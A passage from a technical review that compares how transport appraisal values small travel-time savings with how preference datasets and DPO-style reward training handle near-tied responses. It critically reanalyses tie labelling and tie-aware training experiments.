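Mackie and colleagues attributed the low value of small time savings largely to the survey itself. A respondent deciding on the spot cannot think of a use for three extra minutes, but a commuter who gains three minutes every day can eventually rearrange the morning to use the time.

Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016), in *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, add that a difference between two options on a page may not affect people in the same way as a change to a real journey over several years. They split the choices of car travellers in the 1994 survey by the size of the time change, the size of the cost change and the price per minute, then fitted the same model to each part. The value of time and its relationship with income and trip length differed between the parts. A survey's average value of time therefore depends partly on which pairs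 of options its designers include. They quote Börjesson and Eliasson, who call size effects "perhaps the outstanding unresolved issue" in this kind of valuation.

Respondents also take shortcuts. Hjorth and Fosgerau dropped people who always picked the option on the same side of the screen. The UK model includes an "inertia" term for respondents who prefer to keep their current journey. In the version that assumes everyone has the same tastes, this preference is equivalent to almost nine minutes of travel time, so a three-minute saving can seldom outweigh it. If a survey offers small savings mainly as alternatives to the current trip and the model has no such term, inertia can be mistaken for an indifference threshold.

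Hultkrantz and Mortazavi, whom Obermeyer and colleagues cite, suggest that people may reject small time savings because working out which option is better takes more effort than the saving is worth. This would create a real threshold in survey choices, but it would be weak evidence of how much travellers gain from a faster train they do not have to choose.

### Do small savings add up?

Governments have to decide whether saving a million travellers one minute each is worth as much as saving 100,000 travellers ten minutes each. Critics of valuing the two equally say that people may not notice a small saving, or may lose it to unreliable journey times. Riley (2010), in *Savings in travel time*, sets out this objection and answers that the size of a saving does not really matter.

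The main argument for Riley's view is that small time savings accumulate across projects. Suppose people can use spare time only in blocks of five minutes, and each traveller already has an unused remainder of between zero and five minutes, with every value equally likely. A project that saves everyone one minute then completes a block for one traveller in five. Each of those travellers gains five usable minutes, so the average gain across all travellers is one minute, the same as if every small saving counted in full.

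Discounting small time savings also makes an upgrade's appraised value depend on whether a government appraises it whole or in parts. Under the Swiss hard threshold, a line upgrade that saves ten minutes is worth 4.20 francs per trip. If the same upgrade is split into five projects that save two minutes each, and each is appraised separately, the total is zero. Hjorth and Fosgerau call this dependence illogical. Five timetable changes that each add two minutes to a journey would likewise be counted as no loss to passengers.

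Obermeyer and colleagues summarise these arguments and give some replies. People with fixed working hours may be unable to combine a few minutes saved in the morning with a few saved in the evening. Others may find rearranging their day too much trouble for so small a gain. Travellers may also get used to each improvement before the next arrives, in which case one large project could persuade more people to switch to the train than several small ones with the same total saving.

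They take no side in the dispute because they regard estimation as a separate matter. Even if the survey alone created the threshold, it still affected the choices used to estimate the value of time. They therefore recommend fitting the threshold, taking the rate for large savings from that model and, if the government rejects discounting, applying that rate to every minute. The third row of the railway example shows this approach, at 2.73 francs per trip.

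A developer could do the same with factual errors by using a model with an accuracy threshold to estimate how heavily annotators penalise the errors they notice, then applying that penalty to every error. The argument about splitting projects also applies, because training changes a language model in many small steps, and a reward that ignored small losses of accuracy would let them add up.

### Current appraisal practice

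For its 2003 values, the UK treated estimating the value of time separately from applying it. The official rate for commuters, 4.22 pence a minute, came from the model with the taper, but it is the ratio of the time and cost coefficients, so it is the rate for savings of 11 minutes or more. Mackie and colleagues argued for using a constant rate whatever the size of the saving.

The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) keeps the constant rate, with values from a newer stated preference study completed in 2015. Analysts must report how much of a project's benefit comes from time savings of up to two minutes, two to five minutes, and more than five minutes, after subtracting the losses in each band. Ministers can then see how far a project relies on small savings, but a minute has the same value in every band. The guidance states that no evidence supports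 different rates, although the surveys contain evidence that respondents would pay less per minute for small savings. The department's position therefore depends on treating that pattern as a poor guide to what travellers gain. The department has since published a newer version of the unit, and the changes described in its *Updates to road freight values of travel time* concern goods vehicles.

Tjiong reported in 2015 that Germany took the opposite approach, discounting small time savings in its appraisals or leaving them out. He argued that the re-estimated UK data cast doubt on this practice.

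## How annotators and datasets treat near-ties

People who build preference datasets must choose which answers an annotator may give to a near-tied pair, and then how those answers enter the training loss. Transport ministries, by contrast, decide how to count small time savings only after the surveys are over.

### Labelling formats

Forced choice hides near-ties. Lambert describes how Anthropic's early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so they couldn't answer "equal". Anthropic then trained its reward model only on which response each annotator preferred, so a barely noticeable preference got the same label as an overwhelming one.

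A graded scale can record how much better one response is than another. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators mark one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They can answer that neither response is valid, but not that the two are equally good. The researchers left out a tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Three to five people judged each pair. In the combined labels, 33% of pairs have only a slight preference and another 22% average out to zero.

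People often use an "equal" button when they have one. Guo and colleagues found ties in 29.4% of a published set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tie rates of 14% for logic, 16% for dialectic and 18% for rhetoric in Webis-ArgQuality-20, a set of 13,952 comparisons between written arguments.

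These rates set a lower limit on the tie rate for equally good responses, because in both the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models ties are most likely at a gap of zero. If one Rao-Kupper threshold produced all the ties in the Arena conversations, ν would be at least 1.83, compared with 1.28 for the Vienna students. Forcing these users to choose would then shrink small gaps by at least 9%, and dropping their ties would inflate small gaps by at least 29%. Many Arena pairs must have sizeable gaps, so the tie rate for equally good responses could be the one half that Chen and colleagues assumed.

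Some formats also separate two good responses from two bad ones. Arena visitors can mark both as bad, but analysts often count that answer as a tie. HelpSteer has a similar option, "neither response is valid." *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, excludes a pair if even one annotator chooses it. A Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish two good responses from two bad ones, because the gap is zero in both cases. A developer could use the distinction by treating "both bad" as two thumbs-down ratings and training with a method that accepts ratings of single responses. Lambert mentions one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

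The table compares the formats. Agreement is weighted Cohen's κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 if annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Near-ties | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three grades each way, no tie | 33% slight, 22% average to zero | 0.49 raw, 0.88 filtered |
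| HelpSteer2 ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for each response | 27% equal | 0.39 |
| MultiPref | Two grades each way, or a tie | | 0.27 |
| Webis-ArgQuality-20 | A winner or a tie | 14–18% | |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | A winner or a tie | 29% | |
| UltraFeedback | A score for each response, from GPT-4 | 17% equal | |

The κ values for MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 ratings come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which restored the pairs that HelpSteer2's builders had removed for excessive disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, removing outlying votes and pairs with widely spread votes raised κ from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing the pairs that averaged zero added only another 0.04.

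### Splitting, grading and discarding

The half-win rule is the oldest of the common treatments in reward learning. Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 for comparisons of simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI used it in 2021 for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. Chatbot Arena's online ratings use a variant. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a draw there updates each model's rating twice, once as a win and once as a loss. Together, the two updates change the first model's rating by η(1 − 2E), where E is the predicted chance that it wins and η is the learning rate. This is twice the change under the half-win rule, η(½ − E).

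Developers who collect grades of preference strength can use them as margins in the loss. Wang and colleagues credit this margin loss to the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, and apply it to HelpSteer2-Preference with margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades. They also propose multiplying the ordinary loss by the grade. The two methods treat slight preferences quite differently, and the table shows how strongly each label widens a reward gap of zero.

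| Label | Ordinary loss | Grade as margin | Loss multiplied by grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Better | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Much better | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

At the start of training, the margin gives a strong preference only 30% more influence than a slight one, while multiplication gives it three times as much. A reward model trained from scratch with the multiplied loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and models trained with the other two losses scored 91.5.

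Both methods assume that a grade means the same thing whoever gives it. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. HelpSteer3-Preference shows how much groups can differ in how they use a scale. In its general, science and programming subsets, labels cluster around "better" on either side, while in the multilingual subset they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three subsets, may have trained them to give firmer judgements. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which come from an older collection, were easier. However, the programming prompts come from the same collection, so neither explanation is enough alone.

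Builders of open datasets usually discard near-ties. Wang and colleagues drop the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs whose preference scores average zero because they regard them as low-confidence labels that might add noise. This leaves 7,118 of about 9,100 pairs. The HelpSteer3-Preference release includes such pairs, but its builders do not train reward models on them. The developers of Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went further than the Llama 3 developers in discarding similar responses. According to Chen and colleagues, the Qwen2 developers sampled several responses to each prompt and paired only those with the highest and lowest reward model scores.

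Other datasets keep equal pairs and still label one response as the winner. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 12.1% of the pairs in a widely used version of UltraFeedback, where every pair has a chosen and a rejected response. In one of these pairs, the question is what the dancer Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses call her a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and both have a score of 8.5. The chosen response lists these facts in a different order and adds "Confidence: 95%".

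These practices matter beyond NVIDIA because human preference data are scarce. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models, and that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Developers who want to train on openly available ties could use the zero-average pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, although no annotator declared those pairs equal and an average of zero can result from strong disagreement.

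### Ten annotators and an even split

Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and see no difference. For another pair, five strongly prefer one response and five strongly prefer the other. The table shows what common methods of combining votes produce in each case. The average counts a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Method | Ten indifferent, ties allowed | Ten indifferent, forced to choose | Five against five |
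|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Tie | Random winner in 75% of pairs, no majority in 25% | No majority |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Every vote kept, Bradley-Terry loss | Gap of 0 | Gap near 0 on average | Gap of 0 |

Even when every vote is kept, a Bradley-Terry model that counts ties as half-wins cannot distinguish ten ties from five wins for each side, because both give a loss of −5 log σ(Δ) − 5 log σ(−Δ). A Rao-Kupper model also estimates a gap of zero in both cases. However, a tie in that model has the same effect on the scores as one win for each side, so ten ties pull the scores together twice as strongly as the five-five split does.

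Either response will do if everyone is indifferent, but if people disagree, a language model that picks between the two at random will give many users the response they dislike, and it might do better to ask what the user wants. In one prompt that Zhang and colleagues examined, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input. An annotator could reasonably prefer either, depending on how they read the request.

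Annotators often disagree about which response is better. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues classified 39% of these pairs as divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if its annotators preferred different responses, but excluded pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

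### Keeping the three closest votes

HelpSteer's method for combining votes is meant to remove outliers, but it can turn an even split into a clear win. It keeps the three votes that are closest to one another, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. It also excludes a pair if those three votes are more than two points apart.

Suppose that all annotators are indifferent but have no "equal" button, so they choose "slightly better" for one side at random. If three people vote two to one, the average rounds to zero and the pair is left out of training. If five people vote, at least three must agree, so the rule always produces a slight preference. Now suppose that half of all annotators find one response "better" and half find the other "better". With five votes, the rule again always produces a preference, but the grade is "better" instead of "slightly better".

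| Annotators per pair | Chance of a winner if all guess | Chance of a winner if opinion is evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The reported agreement is therefore hard to interpret, because if five annotators all guessed in this way, the three remaining votes would always match and κ would be 1.

HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response's helpfulness separately and also compared the responses directly. Of the pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still had a winner in the direct comparison. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their view that comparison detects finer differences than rating. They may be right, but with three to five annotators per pair, random guessing alone could produce a winner in 25% to 100% of cases. Researchers could test this properly if every vote were published.

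About a third of the discarded pairs that averaged zero in direct comparison had helpfulness scores at least a point apart. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between annotators.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and, separately, on every individual vote. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the majority-trained model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79%. On pairs that most annotators had marked as ties, the average was still 66%. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, which is better for the ties but also reduces the model's confidence in clear wins.

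Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps identify pairs that divide annotators, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The model trained on majority votes scored 0.46 and the one trained on every vote scored 0.44, so neither did better than chance. A reward model generalises from other pairs and probably learns features that most annotators like. If one of those features divides annotators on a particular pair, the model will still give that pair a large reward gap.

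They then trained a model that gives each response a reward distribution with a mean and a variance. If a draw from the distribution of the reward difference falls between −0.5 and 0.5, the predicted label is a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. This is the graded Glenn-David threshold model, except that the amount of noise varies from pair to pair.

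The extra parameter separates the two groups of ten annotators. With an average difference of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts ties 90% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts ties 13% of the time and significant preferences 62% of the time, split evenly between the two responses. On MultiPref, this model scored 0.62 at identifying divided pairs and matched the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model's 66% accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred. Because it still misidentifies many pairs, a developer could use it to choose pairs for more annotation but not to replace the extra votes.

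Response times might also help identify near-ties when annotators have no "equal" button. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions, evidence builds up as a random walk until it reaches one of two limits. Choices then follow the logit exactly, and the average decision time is proportional to tanh(Δ/2)/(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between the options. A choice with a gap of 1 takes 8% less time than one between equals, and a choice with a gap of 3 takes 40% less. Ten people with firm but opposite views should therefore decide faster than ten who are indifferent, even if both groups split five to five. But with long chatbot responses, differences in reading time could easily hide the effect, and an indifferent annotator who immediately clicks at random would look decisive.

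### What a declared tie means

Rating systems for chatbots treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on about 160,000 comparisons from three Arena datasets, in which 30 to 40% of the results were draws. They predicted each result from the current ratings, then updated the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, while skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. The gains are small; on comparisons of search tools, for example, the accuracy of Bradley-Terry ratings rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

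Draws depended more on the question than on the difference between the two models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on queries that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. Draws were less common, by 4 to 11%, only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences.

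A threshold model also predicts a weak link between draws and rating gaps. If equally rated models draw 35% of the time and the Rao-Kupper model applies, models 100 Elo points apart should draw 33% of the time, and those 200 points apart 26%. Much of the flat pattern is therefore unsurprising, although the small drop for the most unequal pairs suggests that ratings matter even less than the threshold model predicts.

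The finding is a stronger objection to using draws to rate models than to using them to train reward models. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a tie on that question reveals little about the models, even though the user is right to call the responses equal. A reward model scores responses, so the tie is useful evidence for training it. But the results cast doubt on using one ν for every prompt. People may declare more ties on easy questions because the responses differ less, or because they stop caring about differences once both answers are correct. In the second case, the threshold itself is wider for easy questions.

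Ties from AI judges are even harder to interpret. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties in only 4.25% of single-turn Arena comparisons, including ties between two poor responses. When GPT-4.1 and the human user both picked a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. On the Webis arguments, larger language models declared fewer ties than smaller ones, and one small model, Mistral-7B, declared ties in up to 92% of comparisons when told to reason step by step.

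Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge can partly detect shared indifference but not disagreement. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed on one, 43% of the pairs that most annotators called ties, and 74% of the pairs where annotators were divided. A developer who replaces several human votes with one AI verdict therefore loses most of the evidence that people disagree.

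### Position, length and style

When annotators have to choose between equally good responses, something other than quality decides. In HelpSteer2-Preference, position may be one factor. The second response is favoured in 56% of the about 3,000 slight preferences, compared with 52% of the about 4,100 stronger ones, a difference larger than chance would normally produce.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the overall imbalance may arise because stronger models wrote more of the second responses or because annotators favour what they read last. If the second responses were better on average, one would expect the imbalance to grow with the strength of the preference. It shrinks instead, which fits annotators using position to break near-ties.

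The evidence on length is less direct. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed and found that length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32%, respectively. In one case, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators often disagreed about how much detail they wanted, so they do not all break near-ties in favour of the longer response.

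A reward model can still learn a general preference for length from such data. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs in which the worse response contains a deliberate error, sometimes a single word. Wang and colleagues' model trained on the English subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were short, but its accuracy fell to 59.8% when only the incorrect response was long. For their model trained on the multilingual subset, whose annotators gave more hedged labels, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

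The English model may have learned its preference for length from clear wins as well as from near-ties, since longer responses are sometimes much better. To measure how much length influences choices in near-ties, researchers would need to pad one response in each pair without adding anything useful, then let one group of annotators declare ties and require a second group to choose. If the second group chose the longer response far more than half the time on pairs that the first group called equal, length would be acting as a tie-breaker.

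## Experiments that add ties to language-model training

In 2024, three groups of researchers trained language models on data that included ties and compared the results with ordinary DPO. These are early results on small models, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. The 2024 papers still contain the closest tests of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses in DPO, because the later DPO work described below mostly changes the margin on wins or uses the model to estimate which pairs are ties.

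### Translations with nearly equal scores

Chen and colleagues made their ties from automatic scores. For each Chinese sentence in a test set, a seven-billion-parameter translation model wrote 32 English versions, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They did the same with a much smaller set of French sentences. For their third task, summarising online posts, they first trained an ordinary DPO model, then treated the pair of summaries with the smallest reward gap under that model as tied for each post.

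They trained ordinary DPO once on the clear pairs alone and once on the clear and tied pairs together, marking the slightly better-scoring version in each tied pair as the winner. They trained the Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions on the same combined data, but labelled the tied pairs as ties. The table gives the best score on each translation task over a range of β values and, for summarization at β = 0.3, the share of summaries that beat a human-written one. The numbers in brackets are KL divergences, which measure how far the model drifted from its starting point.

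| Training | Chinese, BLEURT | French, COMET | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29.0) | 86.5 (10.7) | 63.7% (10.0) |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 66.6 (18.2) | 86.5 (8.5) | 58.6% (4.5) |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 (11.7) | 86.1 (15.5) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 (13.3) | 86.3 (10.3) | 68.8% (22.5) |

The Chinese column leaves out a DPO run that reached 67.7 with translations three times as long as the reference. COMET, another automatic metric, was not used to choose the pairs.

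On the Chinese task, the starting model scored 61.6. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced its 5.5-point gain by about half a point, and the tie models avoided that loss. They also matched the best score of DPO on clear pairs with less than half the drift. But the largest β that Chen and colleagues tried for DPO on clear pairs was 1.55, where the drift was still 29.0 and the score had not begun to fall. It is therefore unknown how well DPO on clear pairs would do at a drift of 12.

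The French runs do overlap in drift, and there the tie models lose their advantage. The best ordinary DPO runs scored higher on COMET than both tie models, and adding ties to ordinary DPO did no harm. As β rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the Rao-Kupper translations grew from 1.1 to 1.57 times the length of the reference, and their COMET score fell from 86.1 to 84.8. In these runs, training on ties did not prevent the long, repetitive translations that BLEURT scores too highly, even though the drift stayed below 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that it can prevent them.

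The evidence for a tie model is strongest on summarization. At similar levels of drift below 30, the Rao-Kupper version's win rate was four to seven points higher than that of DPO on clear pairs. Each win rate comes from 256 summaries and has a standard error of about three points, but the lead appears at four levels of drift. The lead disappears at higher drift, with DPO on clear pairs reaching a win rate of 71.5% at a drift of 57. Davidson's version matched that rate, but the Rao-Kupper version never reached it.

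Chen and colleagues checked whether the tied summaries were close in quality by swapping the winner and loser in every tied pair and training with ordinary DPO again. The win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference of six summaries, so this test detected no useful information in the original choice of winners.

When annotators split evenly on a pair, the exact DPO solution also keeps the starting model's odds between the two responses. Half of the translation pairs were ties by construction, so half of the data favoured keeping those odds. This can explain the smaller drift, but drift would also be smaller if the tie labels were wrong, because a tie label pulls any pair back towards its original odds.

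Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout, and their results show how much a single run can vary. Davidson's version produced French translations 4.35 times as long as the reference at β = 0.5, but only 1.07 times as long at β = 0.3 and 1.06 times at β = 0.7.

### Reward gaps on tied translations

Chen and colleagues also measured each model's reward gaps for 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs of translations outside the training data. These are the averages and standard deviations at β = 0.1.

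| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

A model trained only on clear pairs predicts strong preferences within tied ones. A gap of 13 implies that annotators would choose one translation more than 400,000 times for each time they chose the other, although BLEURT rated the two almost the same. The average is near zero only because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Dropping ties may therefore produce a model that predicts strong but arbitrary preferences between good answers.

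Training ordinary DPO on the tied pairs as well cut the spread on ties from 13.2 to 4.8, but it shrank the gaps on clear pairs by a similar proportion. Relative to the average clear gap, the spread on ties rose from 1.6 to 2.0, whereas it was between 0.4 and 0.5 under the two tie models. So the tie labels helped the model separate tied pairs from clear ones and didn't only rescale the gaps.

The classification test is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues labelled each pair with its most likely outcome under the Rao-Kupper model. Accuracy rose from 60.1% for DPO trained on clear pairs to 67.0% for ordinary DPO with the ties included, and to 73.1% for the Rao-Kupper version. About half of the improvement therefore came from including the ties, even though their winners were nearly arbitrary, and the rest came from changing the loss.

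With ν = 3, a tie is the most likely outcome only when the gap is smaller than 0.85. DPO on clear pairs produces much larger gaps, so it classified only 33% of ties correctly, compared with 87% of clear wins. Some of its disadvantage comes from the larger scale of its gaps, which a developer could correct for without retraining by choosing a wider cut-off. A fairer test would tune the cut-off for each model on separate data before measuring accuracy.

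### Ties labelled by language models

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues had access to a large dataset with ties declared by annotators. Liu and colleagues instead used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to label whether the replies in each of the more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs were equally good. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2%), compared with 29% ties in the Chatbot Arena conversations.

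The counts also fit poorly with ν = 5, the threshold that Liu and colleagues used. The fitted gap is at most 2.94 for 84% of the pairs. If ν were 5, a fitted gap of 2.94 would correspond to a true gap of 3.85, at which annotators would declare a tie 9% of the time. They would do so more often at smaller gaps, so ties should make up at least 7% of the dataset. Either the two language models had a much narrower threshold or they were reluctant to answer yes.

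Liu and colleagues chose that value of ν in an experiment without ties. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on the original forced choices, using their bias correction, and measured how often it ranked the annotator's chosen reply higher.

| ν | 1 (ordinary DPO) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.533 | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.596 |

To the four decimal places given in the paper, all four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set very probably had 240 pairs or a multiple of that number. If it had 240, the best model got 17 more pairs right than ordinary DPO, which is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of that size. The researchers picked the winning value on the same test set, which exaggerates its lead.

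The correction formula, as printed, also enlarges small gaps instead of shrinking them. At ν = 5 it multiplies them by 1.8, so for small gaps the method is the same as ordinary DPO with β at 0.18 instead of 0.1. With the sign corrected, it would be close to ordinary DPO with β at 0.056. In either case, the experiment lacks the obvious baseline, DPO with a tuned β.

The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the correction. In comparisons with a winner, its replies beat those of ordinary DPO 55.8% of the time with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. The higher figure would need about 300 such comparisons to exceed 50% by twice the sampling error, and the lower one about 730.

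Liu and colleagues mixed tied and untied pairs in different proportions. They trained one model with the Rao-Kupper loss and another with ordinary DPO, which kept the original winner of each tied pair. The Rao-Kupper model's win rate rose with the share of ties. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen was the judge, the win rate was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. It was highest when the pairs were all ties, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that tied samples improve the model.

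A simpler explanation fits the all-ties result. A DPO model starts as a copy of the reference model used to compute its rewards, so every reward gap starts at zero. The Rao-Kupper loss on a tie is lowest at zero, so training only on ties leaves the model unchanged. The result therefore shows that ordinary DPO made the model worse by training it on a small set of near-arbitrary winners. The learning rate was twenty times the one Chen and colleagues used, which may have added to the damage. This is a good reason not to assign winners to ties, but dropping the ties would avoid the harm equally well.

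### Equal scores and arena votes

Guo and colleagues trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Up to 30% of the pairs in a set were ties, meaning GPT-4 had given both responses the same score. Ordinary DPO treated one response in each tied pair as the winner, while their method, TODO, used the Rao-Kupper losses. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

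| Ties in the data | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO scored higher than ordinary DPO in every row, but the pattern for Mistral does not look like an effect of ties. If ties with arbitrary winners hurt DPO, its score should fall as their share grows. Instead, it rose by 4.3 points when a tenth of the pairs became ties and fell by 5.2 between 20% and 30%. TODO also fell at 30%, by 3.8 points. TODO's biggest lead, 4.8 points, came with no ties in the data, where the methods differ only by a fixed margin. One bad DPO run could have produced that lead. Before preference training, Mistral scored 69.33 and Llama 71.06. Only one of the eight Llama runs ended above its starting score.

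TODO's lead was more consistent on RewardBench, where it was ahead in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.8 points without ties in the training data and 1.7 points with them. Ties are unlikely to be the source of the lead, since it did not grow when they were included. For Mistral trained without ties, 91% of the total improvement came from one of the five categories, which was built from older preference data.

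Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had marked 17% of the pairs as ties. Of the 2024 experiments, this one bears most directly on how to use an "equal" button. They tried several thresholds (log ν) on both datasets and measured accuracy on 1,500 pairs with a clear winner.

| Threshold | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
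|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 76.40 | 75.00 | 77.47 | 76.33 |
| 0.1 | 77.20 | 76.40 | 76.80 | 78.47 |
| 0.2 | 77.67 | 76.40 | 77.00 | 77.93 |
| 0.5 | 77.33 | 76.87 | 77.53 | 77.87 |
| 0.8 | Diverged | 75.47 | 77.27 | 76.40 |

On UltraFeedback, TODO was less accurate with ties than without them at every threshold for which both runs finished. A margin alone gave the best results. On the arena votes, adding ties raised TODO's accuracy at the three lowest thresholds and lowered it at the highest. Human ties may carry more information than equal scores from GPT-4, but the evidence is weak. The best run with arena ties got 15 more test pairs right than ordinary DPO without ties, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 16 pairs.

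The best arena threshold is also too small to describe the data. A tie rate of 17% over all pairs requires a Rao-Kupper threshold of at least 0.34. At 0.1, even equally good responses would tie only 5% of the time, so a developer who estimated the threshold from the labels would never get 0.1. In these runs, the threshold was a hyperparameter that adjusted the margin and the weight of ties, not a measurement of indifference.

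Guo and colleagues wanted a threshold that kept the initial loss to at most 1.0 on a win and 1.5 on a tie. This allows values between about 0.45 and 0.54, and they give 0.5 as their setting. But the scores they report for TODO in their comparison with other methods match their runs with a threshold of 0.1.

The evidence for adding ties is stronger on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions marked by GPT-4o. Adding ties raised TODO's score in all six comparisons with a threshold of 0.5 or less, by an average of 0.26 for UltraFeedback and 0.15 for the arena votes. But its three UltraFeedback runs with ties averaged 5.94, the same score as ordinary DPO without ties. Without ties, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered TODO's score from 5.85 to 5.44, and raising it to 0.5 brought the score back up to 5.73. These changes are as large as most of the differences between methods.

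Ties did have one clear benefit, which was to stop training on UltraFeedback from diverging at a threshold of 0.8. Guo and colleagues set β at 0.01, so a winner reaches a margin of 0.8 only when training has multiplied its odds against the loser by e⁸⁰. Without ties, almost nothing keeps training from pushing the odds that far, whereas each tied pair moves the margin between its two responses back toward zero.

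### What a margin does without tie labels

The Rao-Kupper loss on wins includes a fixed margin, so a tie model could beat ordinary DPO even if its tie labels were useless. Chittepu and colleagues tested a fixed margin of 1 without tie labels. Their version of UltraFeedback marks a winner in every pair, including the 12% with equal scores. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model six times with each method, which shows how much the results vary between runs.

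| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Fixed margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 71.15 ± 0.18% | 71.18 ± 0.28% |
| RewardBench | 75.46 ± 0.21 | 75.78 ± 0.29 |
| Win rate against ordinary DPO | | 54.9 ± 0.34% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 11.74 ± 0.74% | 11.74 ± 1.04% |

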